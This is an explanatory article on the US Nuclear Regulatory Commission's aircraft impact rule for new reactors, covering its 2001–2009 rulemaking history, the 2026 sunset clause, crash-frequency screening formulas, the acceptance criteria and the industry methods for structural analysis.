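# The NRC Aircraft Impact Rule: Regulating a Deliberate Attack Without Estimating Its Probability

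## How US nuclear regulation treats accidents and attacks

The aircraft impact rule (10 CFR 50.150) is a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. It requires applicants for approval of new power reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft struck the plant, and to show that the design would keep its most important safety functions. The NRC issued the rule in June 2009, in *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009). In April 2026, in *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the agency added a clause that ends the requirement on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

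The aircraft impact rule is unusual because it assumes that a crash happens. Nuclear regulators mostly decide whether a plant must survive an event by judging or calculating how often it would happen. The rule has no such step, so an applicant gains nothing by arguing that an attack is improbable.

A reactor's core holds the nuclear fuel, which keeps producing heat from radioactive decay long after the reactor shuts down. Without cooling, the fuel can overheat, melt and release radioactive material. The containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor, holds in such a release. Used fuel goes from the core to the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water that cools the fuel and shields workers from its radiation. The 2009 rule requires that the core stay cooled or the containment stay intact, and that the spent fuel stay cooled or its pool stay intact.

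### Which events a plant must survive

US reactor regulation begins with a list of design basis events, which a plant must be designed to survive under the NRC's full, conservative safety requirements. Examples in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* include a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, the ejection of a control rod, and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that drives water through the core. Designers analyse these events using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and the equipment that must work during them is subject to the NRC's strictest quality controls.

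A beyond-design-basis event is one outside that list. The NRC's glossary entry on *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes these as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they "were judged to be too unlikely". The NRC still regulates some of them, with separate rules for a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and for a reactor that fails to shut down rapidly when it should. The NRC added these rules after operating experience and risk studies revealed dangers that the original list had missed. They generally allow more realistic assumptions and lighter quality requirements.

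The Commission put the aircraft crash in this second group. The NRC explained in 2009 that a wall or cooling system that a designer adds solely to meet the aircraft rule therefore does not have to meet the requirements for design basis equipment.

The main definitions section of the NRC's reactor regulations, 10 CFR 50.2, defines neither of these terms. Designers have traditionally taken their events from the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review applications, but its list suits large water-cooled reactors better than newer types. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would add both definitions. Draft guidance issued with it would sort events mainly by the frequency of the initiating event, the first occurrence in a chain that could lead to damage, but would also use some qualitative criteria. The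 NRC chose initiating events because sorting whole chains of failures would typically require each applicant to do a full risk assessment. Comments closed on August 31, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine that he was aiming for the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

That proposal would make it more important to settle how the regulations classify a deliberate attack. The NRC expects the new definitions to remove some events from consideration as not credible, but only events that no regulation specifically addresses. Airliner impact is therefore not removed while 10 CFR 50.150 stands. If that rule lapses, designers will need another reason to consider an airliner impact. A scheme based on initiating-event frequencies is poorly suited to providing one, because it is hard to assign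 a frequency to a person's decision to attack.

### Adequate protection and safety enhancements

US nuclear regulation also distinguishes between adequate protection and safety enhancements. The Atomic Energy Act, the statute under which the NRC works, sets a standard of adequate protection of public health and safety, which the agency must enforce regardless of cost. Anything beyond that standard is a safety enhancement, and the NRC can weigh its benefits against its cost.

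The two distinctions are separate, so measures for events beyond the design basis can still be compulsory. Besides the aircraft impact rule, the NRC requires every power reactor to have plans for keeping fuel cooled after explosions or fire destroy large areas of the plant. This requirement was at 10 CFR 50.54(hh) in 2009 and is now at 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2). An airliner crash could cause such damage. The event is beyond the design basis, but the NRC considers the plans necessary for adequate protection.

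The aircraft impact rule covers much the same catastrophe, but the NRC treats it as an enhancement rather than as necessary for adequate protection. In 2009 the agency reasoned that plant staff could deal effectively with large fires and explosions by using the plans the other rule required, so resistance built into the structure added to protection that was already adequate. That inference is debatable because it relies on people doing difficult things in a burning plant, but the NRC's 2026 defense of the sunset clause depended on it. In response to objections, the agency said that a rule that was never necessary for adequate protection could be removed without losing that protection, so long as no new circumstances had arisen.

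### Two ways to analyse safety

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) distinguishes deterministic regulation, which assesses safety without considering how probable an event is, from risk-informed regulation, which considers both probability and consequence.

In a deterministic analysis, the engineer assumes that a pipe breaks and calculates whether the emergency cooling keeps the fuel below its temperature limit, which gives a pass or a fail. A probabilistic risk assessment starts from how often pipes break. The analyst then follows the branches, such as whether the pumps start and whether the backup power comes on, multiplies the probabilities along each branch, and adds the results for the branches that end in damage. If a certain break happened once in 10,000 years and the cooling then failed one time in 1,000, that chain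 would damage the core about once in ten million years. Two common results are the core damage frequency and the large early release frequency, which is the rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactivity outside the plant before people nearby can get away.

Most American licensing still relies on the first, deterministic method. The NRC describes its two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, as "largely based on deterministic analyses", while the newer Part 53 requires applicants to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. But the two methods overlap, because the decision to put a pipe break on the deterministic list and leave out a meteorite was essentially a judgement about frequency.

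For an aircraft, the arithmetic of a risk assessment comes down to two factors:

frequency of damage = frequency of the crash × probability of damage if the crash happens

The aircraft impact rule sets a requirement for how a plant must withstand a deliberate crash, without estimating how likely the attack is. For accidental crashes, the NRC first estimates the probability of a crash, and if it is low enough, the NRC does not evaluate what the crash would do to the plant.

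### The design basis threat

The security counterpart to the design basis event is the design-basis threat. The NRC glossary's entry on the *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it by the type, composition and capabilities of the attackers whom a plant's security must be built to stop. The definition does not include frequency. The NRC specifies the attackers, and the plant's guards must be able to beat them; the owner does not size the guard force by calculating how often armed attackers will arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the threat as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. Congress has required the NRC to test this ability at least once every three years, with exercises in which a mock attacking force tries to enter the plant's vital area and simulate damage to key safety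 equipment.

So nuclear regulation had a way of handling intelligent enemies without probabilities well before the aircraft rule. Likelihood does enter indirectly. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, the agency follows intelligence on what potential adversaries can do and uses it to decide how much protection is enough. Most of that analysis is not public, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of it concerns what attackers could do and how much concerns what they are likely to try.

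The design basis threat does not include an attack by aircraft, because the NRC holds that a private guard force cannot reasonably defend against one and that such an attack is in the nature of an act by an enemy of the United States. The safety rules had a procedure for aircraft, but it concerned accidents, so neither the security rules nor the safety rules clearly covered a deliberate airliner crash.

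### How the NRC handles an accidental crash

That procedure is section 3.5.1.6 of the Standard Review Plan. The NRC published the current text, Revision 4, as *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) and still cited it as guidance in April 2026.

The reviewer starts with a map. A site passes without any calculation of crash frequency if it lies far enough from air traffic, and it has to clear all of these distances:

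- For an airport between 5 and 10 miles away, the number of take-offs and landings a year must be below 500 times the square of the distance in miles. Beyond 10 miles the multiplier is 1,000. An airport 8 miles off could thus have up to 32,000 a year, and one 15 miles off up to 225,000.
- Military training routes must be at least 5 miles away, and busy routes (over 1,000 flights a year) or unusually stressful activities such as practice bombing need a closer look even then.
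- The nearest edge of a federal airway, a holding pattern or an approach pattern must be at least 2 miles away.

A site that fails any of these gets a detailed review. For aircraft passing along an airway, the guidance offers this formula:

P = C × N × A / w

P is the expected number of crashes into the plant per year. C is the in-flight crash rate per mile flown. N is the number of flights a year along the airway. A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, which is larger than its footprint because a descending aircraft can clip a tall building or skid into a low one. The last term, w, is the width of the airway in miles; if the plant lies outside the airway, the reviewer adds twice the distance from the plant to the airway's edge.

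The formula can be derived by treating the plant as a rectangle with length L along the airway and breadth B across it. An aircraft flying past has a chance C × L of crashing during the stretch that would bring it down level with the plant. If it is equally likely to come down anywhere across the airway's width, w, the chance that it also lines up with the plant is B / w. Each flight therefore has a chance C × A / w of hitting the plant, where A is the plant's area, L × B. Multiplying this by the number of flights gives the total for all flights.

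For commercial aircraft the NRC gives a value for C of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or four crashes in every ten billion miles flown. Take a plant with an effective area of 0.02 square miles (about 13 acres) under an airway 10 miles wide that carries 50,000 flights a year. These last three values are illustrative. Then

P = (4 × 10⁻¹⁰) × 50,000 × 0.02 / 10 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per year

or one crash in 25 million years. The NRC's screening level is about 10⁻⁷ per year, one in ten million. The hazard falls below it, and the designer need not consider an accidental airliner crash any further.

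The 10⁻⁷ level applies to accidents that would expose the public to more radiation than the NRC's siting guidelines allow. Not every crash would do that, so a plant whose total crash frequency is already below the level meets the test with a margin. Under the guidance, a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per year for such exposures is also acceptable if rigorous and realistic analysis indicates that the true rate could be lower. The reviewer must apply the test to the combined results for every nearby airway, airport, holding pattern and military area. The 50,000 flights a year in the example is about 137 a day, and above 100 a day, according to the guidance, the analyst may need a more detailed study to get a proper value for the crash rate. With the other numbers unchanged, the example would reach the screening level at 125,000 flights a year.

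If the applicant cannot screen out a hazard, the crash becomes part of the design basis. The applicant then specifies the weight, speed and other characteristics of a design-basis aircraft, and the plant must be able to withstand the impact and fire, shut down safely and keep any release within the dose guidelines. A light aircraft from a busy local airfield could therefore be subject to the NRC's full conservative requirements, even though a hijacked airliner, which would do far more damage, stays beyond the design basis.

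The standard methods also rest on outdated flight data, as Joseph (2020) pointed out in *Update on Aircraft Impact Analysis Using FAA Radar Data*, slides prepared for the US Department of Energy. Joseph added that aircraft now navigate by satellite from point to point, so they no longer keep to airways. If so, N and w describe a traffic pattern that has partly disappeared. Analysts can correct for this with radar tracks, as Joseph proposed.

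### Why the calculation fails for a hijacker

The formula would not work for a deliberate crash, however much radar data was available. Its crash rate, C, comes from records of flights on which something went wrong while the crew was trying to stay in the air. A hijacker can crash a plane that is working properly, so better engines and weather forecasts lower C without making attacks less likely.

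The geometric factor also does not apply to a deliberate attack. In the worked example, an aircraft that came down at random in the mile of airway beside the plant would have one chance in 500 of hitting it, because the plant takes up 0.02 of those 10 square miles. That factor is a large part of why the result is as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸. If someone is aiming at the plant, the chance of a hit depends on how well they can fly. An inspection procedure that the NRC (2020) issued for its aircraft impact rule reflects this. It describes an impact speed and angle that take account of how well both experienced and inexperienced pilots can control a large airliner at low altitude.

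Air traffic near the site also matters much less for an attack than for an accident. An attacker needs only one aircraft, which can come from anywhere within range. At 500 miles an hour, an airliner covers the 10 miles in the airport test in a little over a minute, so a site that passes on distance alone has almost no added protection against a hijacking. Analysts also cannot add up separate hazards as if they were independent, because one group may hijack several aircraft on the same morning.

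For attacks, an analyst could instead multiply the number of attempts per year to crash an airliner into any nuclear plant by the share of attempts aimed at this plant and the chance of a hit. If, for illustration, there were one attempt a century, a one-in-fifty chance that this plant was the target, and even odds of hitting it, the result would be 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 2,500 times the accidental figure and far above the screening level. With one attempt in a million years, the result would be 10⁻⁸, well below that level. But there is no long record of attempts from which to choose between these rates, as there is for miles flown and aircraft lost. The share aimed at any one plant may also change with how well that plant is protected compared with its neighbours.

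In defending the sunset clause, the NRC still appealed to likelihood, arguing that tighter aviation security and hardened cockpit access since 2009 had made the initiating event "significantly less likely to occur". A decrease is plausible, but the agency put no number on it. The NRC also noted that applicants would still have to assess aircraft hazards under its siting rules, and cited section 3.5.1.6 as the guidance. That requirement is a real safeguard against accidental crashes, but it does not extend to deliberate ones. The agency acknowledged in the same document that ending the rule would free some designers from considering an intentional airliner impact at the design stage.

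## How the rule was made, 2001 to 2009

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC studied what an airliner crash would do to operating nuclear plants. With experts from several Department of Energy laboratories, it examined structural failure, shock and vibration, and fire at a limited number of plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), which collects the commissioners' votes, includes a draft notice they marked up in late 2006 that reports the results. According to the notice, a crash at the plants studied was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. If it did, there would be time to carry out emergency plans. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said more bluntly that in the vast majority of cases an attack would cause nothing worse than "a very expensive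 industrial accident".

Those findings were incomplete, since more site studies were under way or planned when the commissioners voted. The public had only a summary of the finished studies, so outsiders could do little to check the calculations.

### Planning to lose part of a plant

On February 25, 2002, less than six months after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered every operating plant to prepare for losing large areas of the site to fire or explosion. The requirement was item B.5.b of a longer security order. Owners had to work out how to maintain or restore cooling for the core, containment and spent fuel pool. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko (2006), in *Potential Closure of the Issues Surrounding the February 22, 2002, Security Orders*, noted that the plans were to rely on existing or readily available resources, so the order did not require owners to rebuild their plants.

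Item B.5.b requires a plant's owner to assume that part of the plant has burned or collapsed and to plan for that damage, whether the cause is an airliner, a truck bomb or something nobody had foreseen. It is therefore broader than the later aircraft rule, which covers only an aircraft impact.

NRC inspections in 2002 and 2003, along with further studies, found that the first plans differed significantly from plant to plant. The agency responded with a list of best practices, asked each plant to consider adopting the relevant ones by August 31, 2005, and inspected all the plants again that year. In August 2006 the Commission, the group of up to five members that heads the NRC, had its staff write down the lessons of all three phases of this work. The Commission's secretary explained in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2006) that the lessons would matter for decisions about the design and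 security of future plants.

The order did not become a regulation until 2009. In October 2006, the NRC proposed putting the duty in its physical security rules. In April 2008, after comments on how the duty would work in practice, the agency proposed moving it to 10 CFR 50.54(hh), among the conditions of every reactor license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2008* dates the vote on the security rule to December 17, 2008, and the NRC published the rule in March 2009. The duty is now in 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2).

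### Why the design basis threat leaves out airliners

Meanwhile, the NRC was revising the design basis threat. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress had told it to consider twelve factors, including attacks by several coordinated teams, large explosives and long-lasting fires. The new rule, which the Commission approved on January 29, 2007, added cyberattacks, boat bombs and attackers from several directions, but not airliners.

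The NRC argued that guards cannot stop an airliner because they may not legally own the weapons needed to do so. Fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles belong to the military, and even a missile crew stationed beside the plant would have had very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire. The NRC therefore left active defense to the military and the aviation agencies.

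Its argument about enemies of the United States is less convincing. It rests on 10 CFR 50.13, which exempts plants from defending against such enemies. The exemption dates from 1967, when there was concern that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, and it was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The September 11 hijackers were not a foreign military. The draft notice also stated that the design basis threat does not depend on who the attackers are or who sponsors them, which is hard to reconcile with excluding an attack because the attacker is an enemy of the United States. Jaczko thought the NRC had not adequately defined an enemy of the state and wanted a separate rulemaking to do so.

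The exemption in 10 CFR 50.13 is also awkward for the 2009 rule. In the notice that issued the rule, the NRC said the exemption means that reactor owners need not "design their facilities" to defend against such an attack, but it also required designers to show that a new plant could withstand one.

The argument about guards explains why they should not have to shoot down an airliner, but not why a building should not have to survive being hit by one. About 820 comments on the threat rule asked for a shield of steel beams and cables some distance from the important buildings, which its supporters called "beamhenge", or for a similar barrier. McGaffigan replied that passive barriers did not belong in a rule defining the attackers whom guards must defeat. He also thought these barriers would add almost no protection at exorbitant cost, given the damage plans, tighter airline security, and an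 arrangement with the military to warn plants about diverted aircraft. With that warning, operators could put a reactor in its safest configuration before impact.

Four commissioners approved the threat rule: McGaffigan, Chairman Dale Klein, Jeffrey Merrifield and Peter Lyons. Lyons warned against regulations that focus too much on one threat, because attackers would change their methods and the national response had already made air attacks less of a danger. Jaczko approved the rule in part and disapproved in part because he wanted it to cover several vehicle bombs at once and attackers who arrive by air. He accepted the exclusion of aircraft crashes because existing plants had their damage plans. But he said new plants "should be designed to withstand commercial aircraft crashes", and he intended to propose such a requirement when the Commission voted on security for new designs.

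### From a security assessment to an aircraft rule

That vote concerned SECY-06-0204, a staff paper of September 2006. SECY-06-0204 proposed a new section, 10 CFR 73.62, under which applicants for new reactors would assess their designs against security threats in general. The assessment would have covered large fires and explosions, the groups of equipment that attackers would need to disable, and design features to protect that equipment against the design basis threat.

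The Commission rejected the plan on April 24, 2007. In *Staff Requirements*, its secretary, Vietti-Cook (2007), instructed the staff to end the 73.62 rulemaking and write an aircraft rule based on Klein's vote, which she attached. Other security rules would cover the equipment that attackers might target. The aircraft requirement would go into Part 52, the regulations under which the NRC certifies standard reactor designs, so that designers would meet it early.

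Klein's version required a designer to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and describe how the plant would avoid or mitigate the effects "to the extent practicable", with less reliance on operators. By practicable he meant realistically and reasonably feasible in engineering terms. A designer could weigh aircraft protection against other technical demands, such as earthquake resistance. Klein opposed a fixed pass mark, for which the NRC would specify one aircraft at one speed with one fuel load. He pointed out that an unlimited number of other crashes were possible, some with larger and faster aircraft.

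Passing one test does not prove a plant safe against every crash, but that is no reason to do without a test. The NRC's conservative analysis of a pipe break also has a fixed limit, although worse accidents are conceivable. Klein himself wanted the notice to state an expectation that new designs would avoid losing core cooling and containment at the same time, though as explanatory text rather than a binding requirement.

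The other commissioners made changes that mattered more for the method. They insisted that the choice of aircraft and crash scenario not be linked to threat assessments or changes in aircraft design, because the rule was meant only to add margin for a beyond-design-basis event. Neither new intelligence about hijackers nor a decade without attacks would therefore automatically change the difficulty of the test. They also asked the public whether the rule should include a firm limit on radiation exposure.

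The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactor Designs* (2007), published on October 3, kept Klein's practicability test and made a strong case for acting at the design stage. Pipes and cables pass through the containment wall at openings called penetrations. Spacing these widely costs almost nothing during design but is effectively impossible in a finished building. The 2002 order could not require such changes because it relied on resources that plants already had or could easily get.

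The proposal did not cover four designs that the NRC had already certified, so a company could have built a new plant to one of them without having to assess the effects of an airliner crash. Klein expected the vendors to assess these designs anyway, because customers would want the assessment and competitors would offer it.

### The comments and the acceptance criteria

The NRC received 32 comment letters from reactor vendors, utilities and their lawyers, groups such as Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two New York State offices, and private citizens. In *Final Rule—Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors*, the paper that took the staff's final draft to the Commission, Borchardt and Cyr (2008) counted 31 letters in favor of requiring an assessment and one against. None supported the rule exactly as proposed. Nearly all the commenters agreed in principle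 that designers should study a crash, but they disagreed on which plants should have to comply.

The possible radiation limit would have required "reasonable assurance" that any release would keep public exposure within the guidelines in Part 100, the NRC's siting rules. The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts* records opposition from three industry commenters: the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association; the law firm Morgan Lewis; and the vendor AREVA. NEI and Morgan Lewis argued that the NRC uses those limits to judge design basis events, so applying them to an airliner crash would suggest that it was one too, and would waste effort on both sides.

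NEI instead suggested the two-part test now in the rule. A design fails the first part only if it loses both core cooling and containment, the outcome Klein had wanted designers to avoid. NEI's suggestion turned his expectation into a pass-or-fail requirement and added a similar one for spent fuel.

NEI's test was stricter than the 2007 proposal, though it may look suspicious that the industry wrote the test for its own designs. A designer could no longer comply by explaining that protection was impracticable. It is less clear whether the test was stricter than a radiation limit would have been. Under a limit, applicants would have had to trace any release to the people it might reach, while NEI's test covers only the condition of the plant.

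The staff accepted only part of the suggestion. The draft that Borchardt and Cyr sent to the Commission on October 15, 2008, required designers to study the effects on all four functions but add only practical protections. A designer would look first for practical ways to keep the core cooled and, if there were none, for practical ways to keep the containment intact. A designer who found no practical way to do either could still have complied. The same order of priority applied to spent fuel.

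Borchardt and Cyr defended this as consistent with the NRC's usual treatment of beyond-design-basis events. They argued that other regulations already ensured adequate protection and that the aim here was to avoid missing opportunities during design. They also thought it might help in extending the rule to designs already certified, where the NRC would have to find that the safety benefits justified the costs. But they told the Commission it could be stricter by requiring that cooling or containment survive. Asking for a realistic calculation of the expected result would preserve the distinction from design basis events.

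The Commission took that option on February 17, 2009. In *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2009), it told the staff to delete the practicality test and insert NEI's two criteria, which applicants would have to meet "using realistic analyses". The NRC later explained that firm criteria made regulation stable and predictable, which a duty to act only as far as practical could not do. The Commission also kept control of any change to the detailed crash parameters, so the staff could not substitute a heavier aircraft or a lower speed on their own.

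### Which plants had to comply

The NRC also extended the rule to new plants built to the four certified designs, at the request of most commenters on the point. The staff's draft would have barred the agency from licensing such a plant until someone had amended the design. The owners of the South Texas Project already faced this problem because they had applied to build two reactors to a certified design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The Commission instead let the license applicant do the assessment and add the protections to its own plant. This avoided a delay, but it meant that plants sharing a design could differ.

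The NRC also extended the rule to plants licensed under Part 50, the older route, on which an owner obtains a construction permit first and an operating license later. With this addition, the rule covered essentially all planned reactors. The NRC exempted plants that already had construction permits, because changing a partly built plant could be very expensive and the agency did not think the change necessary for adequate protection. It also left out operating plants because it considered their designs and damage plans adequate.

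### The final vote

The February 2009 memo records no dissent on the aircraft rule, although it records Jaczko's full dissent from one other decision that day and partial dissent from another. The Commission then consisted of Klein, Jaczko, Lyons and Kristine Svinicki. The aircraft rule required plants to withstand a crash, as Jaczko had urged in his vote on the threat rule, but still treated the crash as a beyond-design-basis event, as Klein had wanted.

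The commissioners had apparently found it hard to agree. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Final Rule on New Reactor Aircraft Impact Assessments* (2009), a press release issued the same day, Klein said that without McGaffigan, who had since died, the Commission might never have found "common ground". McGaffigan's role in the agreement is consistent with his opposition to steel barriers around existing plants, since strengthening a design before construction is much cheaper. The NRC published the rule on June 12, 2009, and it took effect on July 13.

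## What the rule requires and how an applicant shows it is met

The current rule, *Aircraft impact assessment* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has four paragraphs. Paragraph (a) sets the test and lists the applicants who must meet it, (b) covers what they must tell the NRC, (c) covers later changes to the design, and (d) is the sunset clause.

### Who must comply

The duty to do the assessment generally falls on whoever first asks the NRC to approve a reactor design. The applicant can be a vendor seeking certification of a standard design for use at many sites, a company that wants to manufacture reactors in a factory, or an owner who wants to build a custom plant. An owner who chooses a certified design that already complies does not have to repeat the assessment. Under Part 50, an owner must do the assessment for the construction permit and again for the operating license, because the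 NRC can issue the permit for a preliminary design and sees the final design only when the owner applies to operate the plant.

Whether the rule applies depends on the date of the NRC's decision, not the date of the application, so the rule also covered designs that were under review in 2009. The four designs that the NRC had certified before then must comply when their certifications first come up for renewal, unless someone has already amended them.

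A vendor can assess only the standard part of a plant because it does not know, for example, which lake, river or cooling tower will carry away the heat at a particular site. The owner of a custom plant knows this and must assess the whole plant. NEI and Morgan Lewis asked for the narrower scope to apply to everyone, but the NRC refused because it wanted each applicant to study as much of the plant as possible. The NRC acknowledged that owners who use certified designs would probably have more work to do later on their plans for large fires and explosions. An owner with a known site can also account for mountains or structures that block some directions of approach.

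### The aircraft

The public description specifies a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long-distance flights within the United States, carrying the fuel typical of those flights. Its speed and angle must allow for pilots of differing skill.

The detailed figures are safeguards information, which is unclassified but withheld from the public by law. The NRC gives designers who qualify for access a curve of impact force against time, the area over which the force acts, and the properties of the engines. An outsider can therefore follow the method but cannot reproduce the result for a real design, and at least one commenter on the 2007 proposal objected to this. The agency said that in choosing the figures it had reviewed the September 11 attacks, consulted other US agencies and foreign regulators, and studied the commercial aircraft that fly in US airspace.

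### The acceptance criteria

A design passes if, after the crash,

(the core stays cooled OR the containment stays intact) AND (the spent fuel stays cooled OR its pool stays intact)

Each of the four functions can survive or fail, which gives 16 possible outcomes, and 9 of them pass. In the worst outcomes that pass, the plant loses one function from each pair. For example, a plant passes if its core melts inside an intact containment while the spent fuel pool loses its cooling but does not leak.

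The condition must hold for every strike location the designer has to consider, but the designer can rely on different functions for different locations. The NRC prefers that designers keep the core cooled rather than rely on the containment, and keep the pool intact rather than rely on cooling the fuel. These preferences make sense because a cooled core produces no large release to contain, and a pool that holds its water gives staff time to restore cooling. The preferences aren't binding, and maintaining two of the four functions is enough to pass, but designers must still consider how a crash would affect all four.

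The technical definitions of "cooled" and "intact" come from NEI's *Methodology for Performing Aircraft Impact Assessments for New Plant Designs* (NEI 07-13, 2011), an industry guide. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.217, which it announced in August 2011 in *Guidance for the Assessment of Beyond-Design-Basis Aircraft Impacts* (2011). The agency received no comments on its own draft guide during a 60-day comment period. Applicants may depart from NEI's method if they justify the change.

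Under NEI's definition, cooling survives if enough equipment still works to meet the success criteria in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. A success criterion is the minimum equipment needed, such as one pump out of two. Designers therefore use the risk assessment to determine what a plant needs, but don't use its estimates of how often things go wrong. A spent fuel pool is intact if no leak lowers the water below the minimum level for normal operation.

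For a containment to count as intact, NEI requires that its wall have no hole and that it stay within its pressure limit, since pressure builds up inside if the core melts. It must stay within that limit until effective measures are in place to cool the damaged core or the containment, and those measures must work indefinitely. An applicant who relies on the containment after losing core cooling may therefore also depend on what people do later in a badly damaged plant.

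These four functions suit reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some may not apply to other types. The NRC said it would handle those other types through exemptions and extra criteria. It did not want to leave them out of the rule, because people might conclude that those reactors did not need to withstand an airliner.

### Realistic analysis

Engineers can try to predict the most likely result instead of using the pessimistic inputs chosen for design basis events. NEI's treatment of concrete shows how much difference this makes.

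Suppose a designer specifies concrete with a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch. Builders normally supply stronger concrete to be sure of meeting the specification, so NEI starts from 4,619. Concrete gains strength with age, so NEI adds 20% if the wall is less than three feet thick. Concrete also resists a sudden load better than a slow one, so NEI adds another 25%. The analyst then uses 6,928 pounds per square inch in the whole-building calculation, 73% above the specified strength.

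Each of these steps is reasonable, but together they remove much of the margin that a conventional calculation would have. NEI's limits on how far steel and concrete can deform before failing also include no margin. An unbiased best estimate is about as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic, which is a concern if a plant only just passes.

NEI makes up for some of this with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. For instance, it assumes that the aircraft always hits flat walls squarely and that heavy machinery inside the building does nothing to slow it down. NEI judges that such assumptions offset the uncertainties, but it does not calculate the net effect.

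NEI was more candid about the method's limits in an earlier version, *Methodology for Performing Aircraft Impact Assessments for New Plant Designs* (2009). It wrote that treating uncertainties such as the actual spread of fire "would overly complicate the assessments", and left them to the plans for responding to the loss of a large area of the plant. The 2011 revision discusses the main uncertainties one by one but keeps those plans as the backstop. The plans depend partly on operators, so the method deals with uncertainty about the building partly by relying on people.

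Designers can do the analysis with calculations, panels of experts or both, provided that specialists generally accept the techniques for making best estimates. The NRC cannot reject an analysis just because a more accurate one is possible, and it cannot insist on conservative assumptions. Designers may still choose conservative assumptions, for instance to avoid a more detailed calculation.

### Reduced use of operator actions

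Operator actions are the steps staff take in the control room, or at backup controls elsewhere, to control the reactor and the plant. The NRC wanted new designs to depend less on these actions than the plants operating in 2009 did. Staff at those plants might have to realign systems to keep the core cooled after losing a large area of the plant. A designer cannot meet the acceptance criteria by relying solely on operator actions.

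The NRC did not say how much a design must reduce operator actions. It judges the protective features as a whole, and designers do not have to cut operator actions to the minimum, because doing so could cause other problems. Read literally, this is a low standard, because the NRC said a design would fail it only if its features, taken together, did not reduce operator actions at all.

The standard method also assumes, as a baseline, that operators shut the reactor down before the aircraft arrives, because NEI expects them to have some warning in most cases. Designers must then check whether the damage could prevent a shutdown if the reactor were still running at impact.

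Designers are also supposed to make the later response easier. The NRC said, for example, that if a designer finds that a fire in a certain area could be controlled with a nearby hose connection or a wider pipe that delivers more water, the designer should consider adding it.

### The legal effect of the two classifications

The NRC's decision to treat the crash as a beyond-design-basis event determines how strictly it regulates each protective feature. Suppose an applicant relies on three walls. Two were already in the design as safety-related equipment, though the designer has thickened one of them, and the third was added only to protect against an aircraft impact. The two original walls must still meet the NRC's full quality requirements for their other functions, while the new wall has to satisfy only the aircraft rule.

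The classification also lets designers count on equipment that is not safety-related if it would survive the crash. Under NEI's method, they can assume that the outside electricity supply still works unless the crash damages it on the site. The applicant must show that its calculations are valid, but they do not have to meet the NRC's strictest quality assurance rules.

Because the rule is a safety enhancement, the NRC could also weigh costs in deciding how broadly the requirement should apply. It decided that owners need not redo the assessment when they renew a license. Reopening a certified design at renewal could have forced owners to rebuild finished plants, because changes the NRC imposes on a certified design normally apply to every plant that uses it.

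The NRC required the four older certified designs to comply at renewal after determining that this would substantially increase the protection of public health and safety. That finding suggests the rule is more than a minor addition, but it is consistent with the agency's view that protection was already adequate, because adequate protection can still be substantially improved.

### Structural damage

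The assessment begins with the containment and the spent fuel pool. NEI separates two kinds of damage, and a wall can suffer one without the other. Local damage occurs when a dense part of the aircraft breaks through a wall, and global damage occurs when the force of the whole aircraft makes the structure collapse.

To assess local damage, analysts treat the engines as missiles, because they are compact and can break away from the aircraft. They calculate the thickness of concrete needed to stop an engine with formulas from tests with solid projectiles. An engine crumples when it hits, so NEI scales the results down to match tests with real engines. If an engine gets through a wall, the analyst estimates its remaining speed and repeats the calculation for the next wall.

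For global damage, the standard load formula comes from the engineer J. D. Riera:

F(t) = P_c + μv²

F(t) is the force on the wall at time t. P_c is the force needed to crush the section of the aircraft at the wall at that moment, μ is the mass per metre of that section, and v is the speed of the part that has not yet hit.

The second term follows from the definition of force as the rate at which momentum changes. In a short time Δt, a length v × Δt of the aircraft, with mass μ × v × Δt, reaches the wall and stops. It loses momentum equal to its mass times its speed, or μ × v² × Δt. Dividing by Δt gives the force, μv².

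Take an invented aircraft section with a mass of 2,000 kg per metre, moving at 100 metres per second. The momentum term is

2,000 × 100² = 20,000,000 newtons, or 20 meganewtons (MN)

At 100 metres per second, the momentum term is 20 MN, roughly the weight of 2,000 tonnes. Doubling the speed to 200 metres per second quadruples the term to 80 MN, whereas doubling the mass per metre would only double it. NEI multiplies the term by 0.9, a factor obtained from a full-scale test in which an F-4 Phantom military jet hit a rigid concrete block. This reduces the two results to 18 MN and 72 MN.

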